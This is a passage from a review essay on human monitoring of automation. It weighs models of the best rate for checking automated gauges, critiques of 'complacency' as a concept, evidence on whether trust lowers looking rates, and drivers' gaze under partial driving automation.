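The sharp contrast in the last column comes partly from assuming that the operator looks at regular intervals. If the gaps between looks varied at random (an exponential distribution), the switch would still come at 2.8 hours. Before that point, the best average gap would be *D* ÷ ln(*rMD*/*c*), which changes gradually with reliability. It would be 2.1 seconds with seven failures in 10 minutes and 2.9 seconds with two. These averages are well below 10 seconds because gaps longer than the deadline have to be rare.

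### A model for the MATB

Moray had argued that even the best sampling strategy misses some signals, so missed signals alone cannot prove complacency. In response, Bagheri and Jamieson developed a normative model for the MATB in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), a chapter of the conference volume *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*. They wanted a benchmark against which to compare the participants in their eye-tracking repetition of the 1993 experiment.

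The model has three looking rates, one each for the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel task. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that novices need 1 second per look, so the three rates can add up to at most one look per second. They gave each task a cost between 0 and 1, which is the share of the task that the person gets wrong:

- For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the person misses.
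- For tracking, it is the share of time that the target spends outside the permitted area.
- For fuel, it is the share of time that the fuel level is outside its limits.

The penalty for each task is 1 if the person never looks at it and 0 if they look every second. In between, the penalty follows an S-shaped curve, on the assumption that an occasional look does little good and that extra looks add little once performance is nearly perfect. The total is the sum of the three penalties, weighted equally because the instructions described the tasks as equally important.

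To fit the curves, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one task at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how well they did. They tested only five people on tracking and three on fuel. The fuel results varied widely because they depended on each person's strategy for using the pumps.

Bagheri and Jamieson then calculated which combination of rates gives the lowest total cost. The answer was almost the same whether the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%. In both cases, a person should look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel task every 8.5 seconds. They meant the result as a reference for comparing strategies and did not expect anyone to achieve it, since participants also have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

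### Why reliability made no difference

Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions. Participants had to handle two of them with the more reliable automation and seven with the less reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson explain that failures come without warning and last 10 seconds at either level of reliability, so an operator has to look equally often to catch a given share of them. For this reason, the deadline case also gives the same interval between looks at both levels.

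But their result also depends on measuring the penalty for misses as a share of failures. If missing every failure in a block carries a penalty of 1, missing one of two carries a penalty of 1/2, and missing one of seven carries 1/7. Each failure therefore counts three and a half times as much when the automation is more reliable, which exactly cancels out the lower failure rate. In the deadline case, *M* stays the same for every failure, so looking eventually stops being worthwhile as failures become rarer, but in Bagheri and Jamieson's model it remains worthwhile however rare they are. Taken literally, the model implies that a person should check the gauges about every 4 seconds for a single failure in 10 hours, because missing that failure would carry the same penalty as leaving the target outside its area for the whole 10 hours.

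A share is a reasonable measure if "equally important" means that each task should carry the same weight, however many failures occur. If it means that each failure matters equally, the researcher should count failures instead. The instructions are ambiguous, and participants may have understood them either way.

The recommended interval of 4.3 seconds is also shorter than the 10 seconds in the deadline case. One likely reason is that participants had to find and correct the fault within that time, not just look at the gauges. Another is that the model does not separately penalize a look that finds nothing. It counts only the lost opportunity to look at another task, which is small once performance on the other tasks is nearly perfect. Bagheri and Jamieson found that a person who looked at the gauges at the recommended rate would catch almost all the malfunctions without automation. They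 question whether the MATB's monitoring task needs automation at all, which also makes it a doubtful model of real jobs where automation saves people work.

### The model applied to earlier data

Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the cost of the strategies that 24 participants used over twelve 10-minute blocks. As in the 1993 experiment, reliability was constant for two groups (high for one and low for the other) and variable for the other two.

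The group whose automation had constant, high reliability had the most costly strategy. These participants looked at the automated gauges significantly less than the others did, and less than the model recommends, and they detected fewer failures. The cost of sampling the other two tasks did not differ significantly between groups. But people in all four groups also tended to depart from the model on those tasks, looking too little at the tracking task and too much at the fuel task.

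The comparisons with the model's best strategy are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The tests for individual groups have 44 to 50 degrees of freedom (which reflect the number of independent observations), but the whole experiment had only 24 participants. Bagheri and Jamieson must have counted several blocks from the same person as separate observations. Those observations are not fully independent, because someone who looks rarely in one block will probably look rarely in the next.

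The high-reliability group's strategy for the gauges got worse over the first three blocks and then improved. By the eighth block, it was about as good as the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this counts against complacency, which other researchers expect to develop as people spend longer with reliable automation. The improvement is evidence against a steady decline, but it does not rule out complacency in the early blocks, when the group looked less than the model recommends and missed more failures. That meets the working definition if the model is the right standard.

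Their detection rate also stayed below the other groups' after their looking had recovered. They may have looked without taking in the readings. With only two failures per person in each block, chance could also have kept the rate low for some time.

Whether the high-reliability group looked too rarely depends heavily on the penalties in the model. By Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, the group should have looked at the gauges as often as the low-reliability group, and its lower rate was a fault. If the penalty for a failure had grown with every second of delay, the best interval between looks would have been nearly twice as long for the high-reliability group as for the low-reliability group (24 seconds versus 13, when a look carries the same penalty as one second of delay), and some reduction in looking would have been correct.

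## Is looking less a lapse or a sensible choice?

"Complacent" is a criticism as well as a description. If the high-reliability group that Bagheri and Jamieson studied had good reason to look at the gauges less, it would be unfair to call them complacent, even though they missed more failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar argument in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray developed it further in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). Other critics think complacency is too vague to explain a missed failure.

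### Missing a failure at the best rate

Moray and Inagaki's main point, which later prompted the MATB model, is that even the best rate of looking misses some signals, so a miss doesn't prove complacency. If an operator watches ten gauges, each look takes 1 second, and a fault appears on a random gauge for 5 seconds, the operator can check only five gauges before the fault disappears. No way of scanning can then catch more than half of the faults. An operator who watched a single gauge but looked at it only every 10 seconds would also catch half, but could have caught them all by looking more often. Both operators would have the same detection score, and only a record of their looking would show that the second could have done better.

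Moray therefore classifies operators by comparing how often they look with how often they should:

- A complacent operator looks less often than the best rate.
- A sceptical operator looks more often than the best rate, which takes time from other work.
- A eutactic operator looks at about the best rate. Moray took the word from the Greek for "well ordered", and it means roughly the same as "well calibrated".

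Researchers who count only detected failures will tend to score the sceptical operator highest, because the harm from looking too often shows up in the other tasks. The classification also depends on the penalties used to calculate the best sampling rate, so the same operator could be complacent under one reasonable set of penalties and eutactic under another.

Moray and Inagaki also object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". The passage appears in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. In the ten-gauge example, urging the operator to try harder would achieve nothing, but a designer could help by making the faults stay visible for longer.

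Parasuraman and Manzey accept that shifting attention from an automated task to the manual ones may be rational, but they argue that performance still suffers and that researchers can measure the loss. A crew that misses a failure is in the same danger whether or not its scanning was sensible. For an airline deciding whether to automate a task, that loss matters more than whether the pilots deserve criticism.

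This reply is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which counts people as complacent only if they monitor less often than some standard. If the standard is the best rate overall, people who shift their attention rationally are not complacent, however many failures they miss. If it is the rate needed to catch nearly every failure, they are complacent, but calling them that no longer implies that they should have behaved differently. Stating which standard applies would resolve much of the disagreement.

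### The folk-model objection

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic criticism that complacency is a folk model, an everyday explanation that people treat as a scientific one. Complacency was their main example. They objected that such models replace one label with another, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations far from the original research.

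*Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (Innes-Jones, 2012) lists some of the terms that writers have used to define complacency, including boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion. Saying that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, and that they were complacent because they were overconfident, does not explain how they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel preferred to name the component behaviours, such as diverted attention or gathering too little information. An eye tracker can provide evidence about some of these behaviours.

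The complaint about refutation applies most clearly when an investigator has no record of monitoring and infers complacency from the missed failure. Merritt and colleagues warn against this circular reasoning.

Innes-Jones notes that little evidence supports calling a construction worker complacent for not wearing a hard hat, since most of the research concerns people monitoring automated systems. The label is still common in accident investigations. Aerossurance, a consultancy, reports that the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance cautions that investigators may have used it as a convenient label. It also relays a criticism that a widely used scheme for classifying human error lists complacency as an adverse mental state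 without defining it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Hollnagel and their colleague David Woods in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008). They argued that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. This distinction matters because a concept measured separately from performance can fail to predict it, and so can turn out to be wrong.

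But they defended three concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on), workload and trust. Their reply supports the concept of complacency only if researchers can measure it independently too. The working definition makes this possible when a researcher records how often people look and sets the standard before seeing who missed the failure. The claim that complacency caused a miss can then be shown to be wrong, for example if the person looked often enough but didn't understand the display. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies to an accident report that has neither a standard nor a record of looking.

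Critics also complain that nobody has explained the psychological mechanism. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) proposes one, using a computer model made of networks of simple units that learn from experience. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the influence of variable reliability and task complexity, and what happens when operators take back control from time to time. This fit suggests that people could come to neglect an automated task through ordinary learning, without feeling self-satisfied or deliberately weighing whether monitoring it is worthwhile. It doesn't show that people learn in this way, because models with different mechanisms might fit the same findings.

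### Does looking follow the cost of a failure?

If people choose how much to look, they should look more when missing a failure would do more harm. Under the models, in the simple case where every second of delay adds to the harm, an operator should look twice as often if the harm per second is four times as great. If people look less because they are tired or their minds wander, the amount of harm should have less effect on how often they look. High stakes can also keep people awake, though, so the size of the change in looking would be more informative than its direction.

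The evidence is indirect. In the 2022 experiment by Sato and colleagues, students who had to meet a demanding tracking target looked less at the automated monitoring task. This shows that people's goals affect where they look, which supports the view that looking is partly a choice. But the experimenters changed the importance of the competing task, not the consequences of missing a failure, and their warning light signalled every failure. In the 2019 experiment, some participants expected to repeat the session if they did badly, but this threat applied to their overall performance.

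Foroughi and colleagues found that people divided their attention equally among three displays of different reliability, which seems to count against a careful choice. An operator who wanted to limit the total delay in noticing failures would look most at the display that failed most often. But if every failure had the same short deadline and was serious enough, looking equally at all three could be the best strategy. Without knowing how serious the participants thought a miss would be, it is hard to say whether they were ignoring the differences in reliability or responding sensibly to the deadlines.

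None of these experiments raised the penalty for missing an automation failure while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by paying participants different amounts for each failure they catch, with the same automation and manual tasks. The important measure would be how often they look at the gauges when no alarm is showing.

### After the first failure

People sometimes handle the first failure of dependable automation particularly badly and do better on later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. This could mean that the first failure cures complacency, but a sensible operator would also change after a failure, because it is new evidence about the system.

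Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from experience, shows how large this change might be. After *n* events with *f* failures, the estimated chance that the next event will be a failure is (*f* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). An operator who has seen 100 events without a failure should therefore put the chance of a failure on the next event at about 1.0%. If that event is a failure, the estimate rises to 1.9%, and after another 100 correct events it falls back to 1.0%.

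A sensible operator would look more after a failure and then gradually relax as the automation worked correctly again, so relaxing is not in itself a lapse. But if an operator watched intently for five minutes and then went back to their old habits, with hardly any new events to learn from, the failure probably startled them rather than changed their view of the system.

The evidence for recovery is mixed. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students were clearly slower than the unaided ones only on the first conflict that the aid missed. This looks like a first-failure effect, except that the unaided students had slowed down by the second such conflict. Bailey and Scerbo found no improvement in detection with experience.

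In Bagheri and Jamieson's high-reliability group, looking recovered only after the first three blocks. These participants had plenty of chances to see a failure before then, so the shock of seeing one failure is unlikely to explain the recovery, and gradual learning fits better.

People also can't learn from a failure unless they notice it or someone tells them about it. Most participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with near-perfect automation did not identify the automation miss, so there is no reason to expect that it made them look more afterwards.

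Comparisons between first and later failures are hard to interpret because people who catch the first failure probably looked more often to begin with. They are likely to do well on the next one even if they learned nothing from the first. To separate learning from existing habits, a researcher could take the people who missed the first failure, tell a random half of them about it, and compare how the two halves sample the display afterwards.

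### Waiting with nothing else to do

People have a good reason to look away from automation when they have other tasks to do. If they also look less when they have no other task and the automation has not changed, a sensible reallocation of attention is a less convincing explanation. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

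Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display showing altitude, speed, heading and flap position. All four readings fluctuated slightly. From time to time, the autopilot made a larger change to one of them, which lasted 3 seconds. Participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the change was in the same direction as the previous one, even if that had been to a different reading. If the direction differed, the autopilot had made an error. There were 154 changes in a session of about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway.

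The researchers varied the time between changes from 8 to 92 seconds because they assumed that people who wait longer become less engaged. Short waits were the most common, and longer ones were exponentially less frequent. The researchers meant this to keep the chance of a change in the next few seconds roughly constant, however long a person had already waited. An operator who knew this would have no reason to look around less during a long wait.

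Participants nevertheless looked slightly less. Ficarella and colleagues analysed eye movements in the 4 seconds before each change, when there was nothing new to attract the eye. After longer waits, participants made fewer fixations and saccades and responded more slowly. If the published estimates are per second of waiting, participants made about 9% fewer fixations after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one, and took about a quarter of a second longer to respond. Accuracy did not clearly change.

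This is some evidence of a lapse, since the participants had no competing task. They may still have had reasons to look less. Scanning four readings for 90 minutes takes effort, and someone who did not know how the waits were distributed might have taken a long wait as a sign that changes had become rarer.

The timing is another possible explanation. After an 8-second wait, the 4-second period began only 1 second after the previous change ended. Some participants may still have been checking the display or thinking about their answer, which would increase their eye movements after short waits. Comparing 30-second waits with 90-second ones would reduce this problem, although the long waits were rare.

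The study also cannot show whether longer waits made people miss more changes, because the researchers removed the trials without a response. They reported that these were about 10% of the total, but 12 participants with 152 required responses each should have produced 1,824 trials. The researchers analysed 1,533, so they left out closer to 16%. The trials without a response are the nearest equivalent to missed failures, and counting how many followed long waits would be more relevant to complacency than measuring a quarter-second delay.

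Time on task had different effects from waiting. Ficarella and colleagues describe visual exploration as falling with both, but fixation and saccade counts stayed stable over the session. Participants blinked more, and for longer, which the researchers interpret as a decline in vigilance, the ability to stay alert. Their responses did not slow, and if anything became slightly faster. Total fixation time per 4-second period fell by about 6% from the first block to the last, and the extra blinking could account for some of this.

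The researchers counted fixations anywhere on the display, not looks at each reading, so the results don't give a sampling rate. Eye movements also predicted performance poorly. A classifier that used them to predict whether a participant's next response would be slow or fast was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had 12 young volunteers follow a rather artificial rule, so it supports the modest claim that people may scan a little less during a long wait even when they have nothing else to do.

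### What the operator has seen and the true risk

An operator who chooses sensibly can still look at the wrong rate, because the choice depends on what the operator knows. Suppose an automated system fails once in 1,000 events. An operator who has supervised 500 events, and would have noticed any failure, has about a 61% chance of having seen none. From that experience alone, an operator who has seen no failures couldn't tell this system from one that fails once in 100,000 events. When each second of delay adds to the harm, the more reliable system would justify only a tenth as many looks.

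If an operator notices only half of a system's failures, the system will seem to fail about half as often as it does. The operator may then look less and notice even fewer failures. Each reduction would be reasonable given what the operator had seen, but the operator would end up looking too rarely for the true risk.

In a railway incident that Aerossurance describes, people drew a similar conclusion from very little evidence. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and nothing happened. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and this time they had a near miss with a train. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. Like the operator who has never seen a failure, they had treated a good outcome as evidence of low risk, although they were not supervising automation.

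In such cases, Innes-Jones would replace "complacency" with risk perception, meaning how dangerous a person thinks a situation is, and risk tolerance, meaning how much danger the person will accept. She cites research by Hunter that linked risky behaviour mainly to misjudging the risk rather than knowingly accepting it. She also cites a study by Dillon and Tinsley in which managers who had experienced a near miss tended to see less risk afterwards and make riskier decisions. Someone who misses an automation failure that happens to do no harm could be falsely reassured in the same way.

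Her distinction is useful because better information could help someone who misjudges the risk but would do little for someone who knows and accepts it. However, the distinction would have the same weakness as the concept of complacency if investigators inferred people's perception of risk from their behaviour. To avoid this, they would have to ask people what they thought the risk was, preferably before anything went wrong.

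In the study by Onnasch and colleagues, students with the two most reliable alarms underestimated the alarms' reliability, yet spent less time looking at the gauges than the other alarm groups, so misplaced confidence doesn't easily explain their behavior. They may have decided that the other tasks deserved the time, or where they looked may have depended on how recently they had seen a failure rather than on the percentage they gave when asked.

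Outside the laboratory, a manufacturer or airline can combine failure records from many aircraft, while a pilot sees only a small part of that history. If pilots look too rarely because nobody has told them about failures elsewhere, the organisation that holds the records bears much of the responsibility. When a system is new, even the organisation may not know the true risk. After 10,000 events without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, so any standard for how often people should look would have to allow for that uncertainty.

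## Does a low looking rate show trust?

An operator who has seen no failures may come to trust a system and look at it less. Many researchers also infer trust from infrequent looking. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, reports that researchers usually assume people trust automation less the more often they look at the area showing it or its task. Some writers also treat trust as the cause of complacency, or even as the same thing. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, write that placing too much trust in a system is "also called complacency".

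A low looking rate may not show trust, because people may look less for unrelated reasons. People who do trust a system may still check it often enough to catch its failures.

Most researchers follow John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people. A person's trust can differ from their behavior. An operator may distrust an alarm but be too busy to check it, or trust it and check anyway because the rules require checking.

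### Do people who trust more look less?

Hergeth and colleagues (2016) put 35 people in a driving simulator and gave them a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust checked the automation less often, and a rise in trust over the session went with a fall in checking. The researchers measured how often drivers looked rather than percent dwell time, so their measure is close to a sampling rate. They consider gaze a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, but say only that it might be possible to infer trust from it after further refinement.

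Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, also found that drivers with more trust in an automated car looked at the road less and paid more attention to another task. They also had lower skin conductance, which rises with sweating and arousal. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted reported trust better than either did alone, which suggests that gaze alone does not measure everything people mean when they say they trust a car. Skin conductance may not measure the rest, though. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because they think these reflect stress more than trust.

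The relationship also depends on where people look and what they are doing. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* reports separate correlations between trust and looking at several areas of the scene. (A correlation of −1 means that looking decreases in a perfect straight line as trust increases, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.) While people waited to cross or were crossing, the correlations for looking at approaching vehicles ranged from −0.07 to −0.34, and only two of the six were statistically significant. While people were busy with a task, the correlations for looking at vehicles were close to zero. The correlations for looking at the crosswalk and the buildings beyond it were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.44. A researcher who counted only looks at the crosswalk could conclude that trust makes people look more.

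### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguished three bases on which people trust automation. For an alarm that monitors gauges, they would be roughly as follows:

- **Performance** is what the alarm does. Someone trusts it on this basis if it has been catching faults.
- **Process** is how it works. Someone trusts it on this basis if they understand its method and think it is sound.
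- **Purpose** is why it exists. Someone trusts it on this basis if they believe its designers meant it for the job they are using it for.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which an aid supported the MATB's system monitoring task. People with more performance-based trust looked at that task less, but the researchers found no such correlation for process-based or purpose-based trust. This makes sense because the value of checking a gauge depends on how likely the alarm is to have missed a failure. In the later three-session experiment by Sato and colleagues, performance-based trust was also the only kind that rose as looking fell.

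The three bases may differ less than they seem to. Researchers would have to test the difference directly, as with the air traffic controllers who caught or missed a conflict.

*Understanding Is Key*, a study of rail signallers that combined workplace observation with a questionnaire, also points to a different basis for trust. Signallers with different amounts of "quiet time" also differed in how well they understood the automation and how much faith they had in it. The researchers suggest that those with more understanding and faith were happier to leave it unmonitored. Understanding, which belongs to process, mattered more than reliability or competence in distinguishing signallers who intervened often from those who rarely did. A signaller may need to predict what the automation will do next, whereas a MATB participant with a warning light has little to understand. The study observed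 behaviour rather than eye movements, so it doesn't directly contradict the gaze results.

### Why studies disagree

Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles on trust and gaze. About half reported that people who trusted automation more looked at it less, and about half found no relationship. One reason they offer for the mixed results is that researchers measure gaze and trust in many ways.

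Differences between trust questionnaires could alone cause much of the disagreement. Two questionnaires used to measure trust in automation, by Jian and colleagues (2000) and Chancey and colleagues (2017), were only weakly related to each other. Two studies that use different questionnaires may therefore disagree about whether trust is linked to gaze, even if their participants behaved identically. The choice of gaze measure may also contribute, since percent dwell time and sampling rate do not always change together.

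Small studies could split evenly on whether trust and looking are related even if a modest relationship existed everywhere. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study with 43 participants would have about a 50% chance of finding it statistically significant, so about half of such studies would miss it by chance. The split therefore doesn't show that trust and looking are unrelated in half of the settings. But if they were unrelated everywhere, far fewer than half of the studies should have found a significant negative correlation, unless researchers mostly published significant results. Averaging the correlations from all the studies would be more informative than counting how many were significant.

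### Which comes first?

Even a consistent correlation would not show that trust makes people look less. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers’ behaviour*, partly addressed this problem by measuring trust before the simulated drive. They sent a questionnaire to 90 people and chose the 20 with the most trust and the 20 with the least. All 40 then rode in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway at 130 km/h. They could not take over but were free to read, text or play games on a tablet. The more trusting group spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities.

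Looking at the road during the experiment can't have caused a difference in trust that existed beforehand. However, the groups also differed in sex, with 14 men and 6 women in the trusting group and the reverse in the distrustful group. The questionnaire also asked people whether they could confidently focus on other activities "rather than monitoring the driving environment". Someone who agreed was partly predicting where they would look, so this item accounts for some of the link between trust scores and gaze. Choosing only people with the highest and lowest trust scores also makes the relationship look stronger than it is among drivers in general. If trust scores follow a bell curve and the correlation among all 90 people were −0.30, it would be about −0.41 among the 40 chosen.

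Changing people's trust experimentally is a better test. Manchon and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which some drivers received information that promoted trust and others received information that lowered it. The first group made longer glances at another task. This is good evidence that what people hear about a system affects where they look, but slightly weaker evidence that trust is the reason, because drivers may also learn from information about what a car can do how much checking it needs.

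Looking can also affect trust. People who miss failures have little reason to lose trust, as Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with near-perfect automation suggested. Trust and looking could therefore be negatively correlated even if trust didn't reduce looking.

People who are too busy to look may instead trust a system less, because they have less evidence that it works. In Karpinsky and colleagues' experiment, harder tracking reduced both looking at the aided task and trust based on the aid's performance and process. They suggested that the extra load lowered trust and that lower trust then reduced looking, although lower trust is usually assumed to increase looking. But harder tracking could also have left less time to look at the gauges, and the lack of evidence could then have lowered trust. In the 2019 follow-up, which added the threat of repeating the session, Sato, Yamani and colleagues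 found that trust increased under high workload. People looked less when tracking was harder in both experiments, so the fall in looking did not show whether trust had gone up or down.

Four invented operators show how workload can hide the relationship between trust and looking. They rate their trust from 1 to 7.

| Operator | Tracking task | Trust | Share of time looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
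| A | Easy | 4 | 16% |
| B | Easy | 6 | 12% |
| C | Hard | 2 | 12% |
| D | Hard | 4 | 8% |

In each condition, the operator with more trust looks at the gauges less. But the correlation across all four operators is zero, because harder tracking lowers both trust and looking. Operators B and C look equally often, although B trusts the automation and C does not. A researcher would have to compare people with the same workload to find the relationship between trust and looking.

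It isn't always clear whether workload causes differences in trust and looking or results from them. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust scanned the driving-related areas more often and reported a higher workload than drivers with high trust, who spent more time watching videos. The researchers suggest that distrustful drivers were more nervous and that their extra scanning was tiring. But some drivers might have found the situation demanding for another reason, and so trusted the car less and watched the road more.

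Gaze can change with workload in ways that a looking rate does not capture. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, measured how unpredictably people's gaze moved between parts of the MATB. Their gaze became more predictable when the tracking task needed more continuous attention. A researcher could misread this as a change in trust towards another task, when it came from the demands of the tracking task.

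### Does trust lead to missed failures?

Trust is not the same as complacency under the working definition, because an operator can trust a very reliable system and still look at it often enough. In Manchon and colleagues' experiment, the simulated system could bring the car to safety if the driver did nothing, so looking away broke no rule and the result can't show complacency.

People's reported trust may also have little to do with how they use automation. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators complete four MATB trials with automation available for every task. They measured the aviators' general tendency to trust technology before the trials and their trust in this automation after each one. Neither measure predicted how much the aviators used the automation, which depended more on the task and the workload. The aviators chose to hand over tracking and resource management more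 readily than the other tasks, and they followed more of the system's prompts to use automation when workload was high.

With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, since a simple correlation with a trait measured once per person has to be stronger than about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Turning automation on is also a different decision from checking it once it is running. An aviator might leave automation on for the whole trial because the workload is high, but still watch it closely because they do not trust it.

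An experiment that Yamani describes in his slides comes closer to the behaviour behind missed failures. It compared a perfect aid with three that were 70% reliable but made different kinds of errors. It distinguished compliance, which means acting as the aid indicates when it gives a signal, from reliance, which means accepting that nothing is wrong when it gives no signal. Errors of any kind lowered trust, but misses had the larger effect on reliance and false alarms had the larger effect on compliance, reducing it more than misses did.

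Trust statistically explained part of the effect of errors on compliance but not their effect on reliance. This fits poorly with the idea that trust causes complacency, because people who overlook an automation miss are relying on the aid's silence. But the experiment was still under review in 2025, and the analysis shows only that differences in trust ratings did not account for differences in reliance. People may have learned how often silence meant safety without changing their answers to general questions about trust.

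To test whether higher trust leads to less looking and therefore more missed failures, a researcher could give a random half of the participants information meant to raise their trust, keep the automation and the other tasks the same, and count unprompted looks and missed failures. If the information raised trust but the two groups looked equally often, any extra misses in the informed group would have to come from something other than less frequent looking.

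### What one person's gaze record can show

A correlation across a group is of little use for judging an individual. Suppose the correlation between trust and looking rate is −0.3, and both follow a bell curve. A person whose looking rate is one standard deviation below average (lower than about 84% of people) then has a 62% chance of above-average trust, compared with 50% if their looking rate were unknown. Even with a correlation of −0.5, the chance would be only 72%.

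Some people look around more than others, whatever they think of the automation. Recording the same person several times would let a researcher check whether that person is looking less than usual. But practice may also reduce looking, so the sessions would need to have similar tasks, workload and amounts of practice.

Looking rates would have to come from situations with similar risks to be compared as signs of trust, because a person's trust in the same kind of system can change with the situation. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, 40 people gave an average trust rating of 5.72 during a low-risk drive and 3.77 during a high-risk one. A driver's looking rate in the low-risk drive would be a poor guide to how much that driver trusted the automation in the high-risk one.

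A good recording can show that a pilot did not look at a gauge for 40 seconds, but the pilot may have trusted the automation, been busy with the radio or not known that the gauge mattered. An investigator could rule out some of these explanations by checking what else was happening in the cockpit and asking what the pilot knew about the gauge. Asking about trust is less useful, because a pilot who has just learned that the automation failed may not remember how much they trusted it before.

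## Where do drivers look when the car steers?

Whether a driver who looks away from the road is neglecting a task depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and step in when necessary. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself within limits, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Reading a phone message for 10 seconds therefore breaks the rules at Level 2 but may be an intended use of the car at Level 3.

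Even at Level 2, nobody expects drivers to watch the road continuously. *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2019) puts the normal share of time spent looking towards the road centre at about 80–90%. Researchers therefore usually compare Level 2 driving with manual driving. This baseline is convenient, but it is not a normative sampling rate, because a driver who no longer steers may need to look at the lane markings less often but also has to catch the car's mistakes.

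Drivers may not fully understand the difference between the levels. In *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues had 52 BMW employees use both levels in a simulator, where the two systems drove identically. The researchers told participants they did not have to monitor Level 3 constantly, and participants' answers about monitoring already differed clearly between the levels before they had used either. Other differences took up to four rounds of practice to become even slightly apparent, and some participants still understood the systems inaccurately after five.

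### Partial automation on real roads

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) recorded ten people who each commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable, and coded the glances by hand from video. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel.

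Those shares do not separate Autopilot from manual driving. With Autopilot on, drivers' longest single glances off the road were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking off the road within a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that drivers became more willing to take occasional very long looks away, which are easy to miss in an average.

*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble et al., 2021) compared how 19 drivers in Virginia behaved with assistance systems active and with the same systems available but switched off. Drivers spent more time looking away from the road when the systems were active, and their glances were longer and more frequent. They were also more likely to browse on their phones.

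In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined glances around 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, while glances at the road were about the same length. Off-road glances related to driving were less frequent with Autopilot on. The most frequent and longest glances were unrelated to driving and went down or to the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of these lasted more than 2 seconds. The total share of time spent looking off the road would not reveal this change, because it stays the same if a driver replaces a look at a mirror with an equally long look at a phone.

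The share of time drivers spend looking off the road can also understate a change in long glances. Ebel, Berger, Lingenfelder and colleagues found that drivers' glances at the car's touchscreen were on average 20% longer at Level 2 than in manual driving, and 12% longer at Level 1, where the car helps with only one part of the task. For a driver who alternates between 5-second looks at the road and off-road glances averaging 1 second, making the off-road glances 20% longer raises the share of time off the road only from 17% to 19%. But if glance lengths follow a typical skewed curve (lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale), the share of off-road glances lasting more than 2 seconds doubles, from about 5% to 10%.

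### Looking around rather than looking away

Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021) note in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* that drivers of automated cars typically look less at the road centre and explore the scene more broadly, so less gaze at the road centre does not always mean more gaze at a phone. They tried to tell from gaze alone whether a car was driving itself. Their statistical models used the share of time spent looking at each of 13 areas, the pattern of moves between areas, or both. The models that used both did best, but the moves contributed more than the shares. The biggest change when the car takes over may therefore be the order in which people look at things.

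Steering accounts for some of the difference. When people steer by hand, they mostly fixate points on the road that the car will reach in 1 to 3 seconds. At 100 km/h, these points are about 28 to 83 metres ahead. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, an experiment at the University of Leeds, examined where people look when they no longer have to steer. According to Pupil Labs, which made the eye tracker, participants drove round an oval track in a simulator. They steered at one end and the car steered at the other, but the view was identical.

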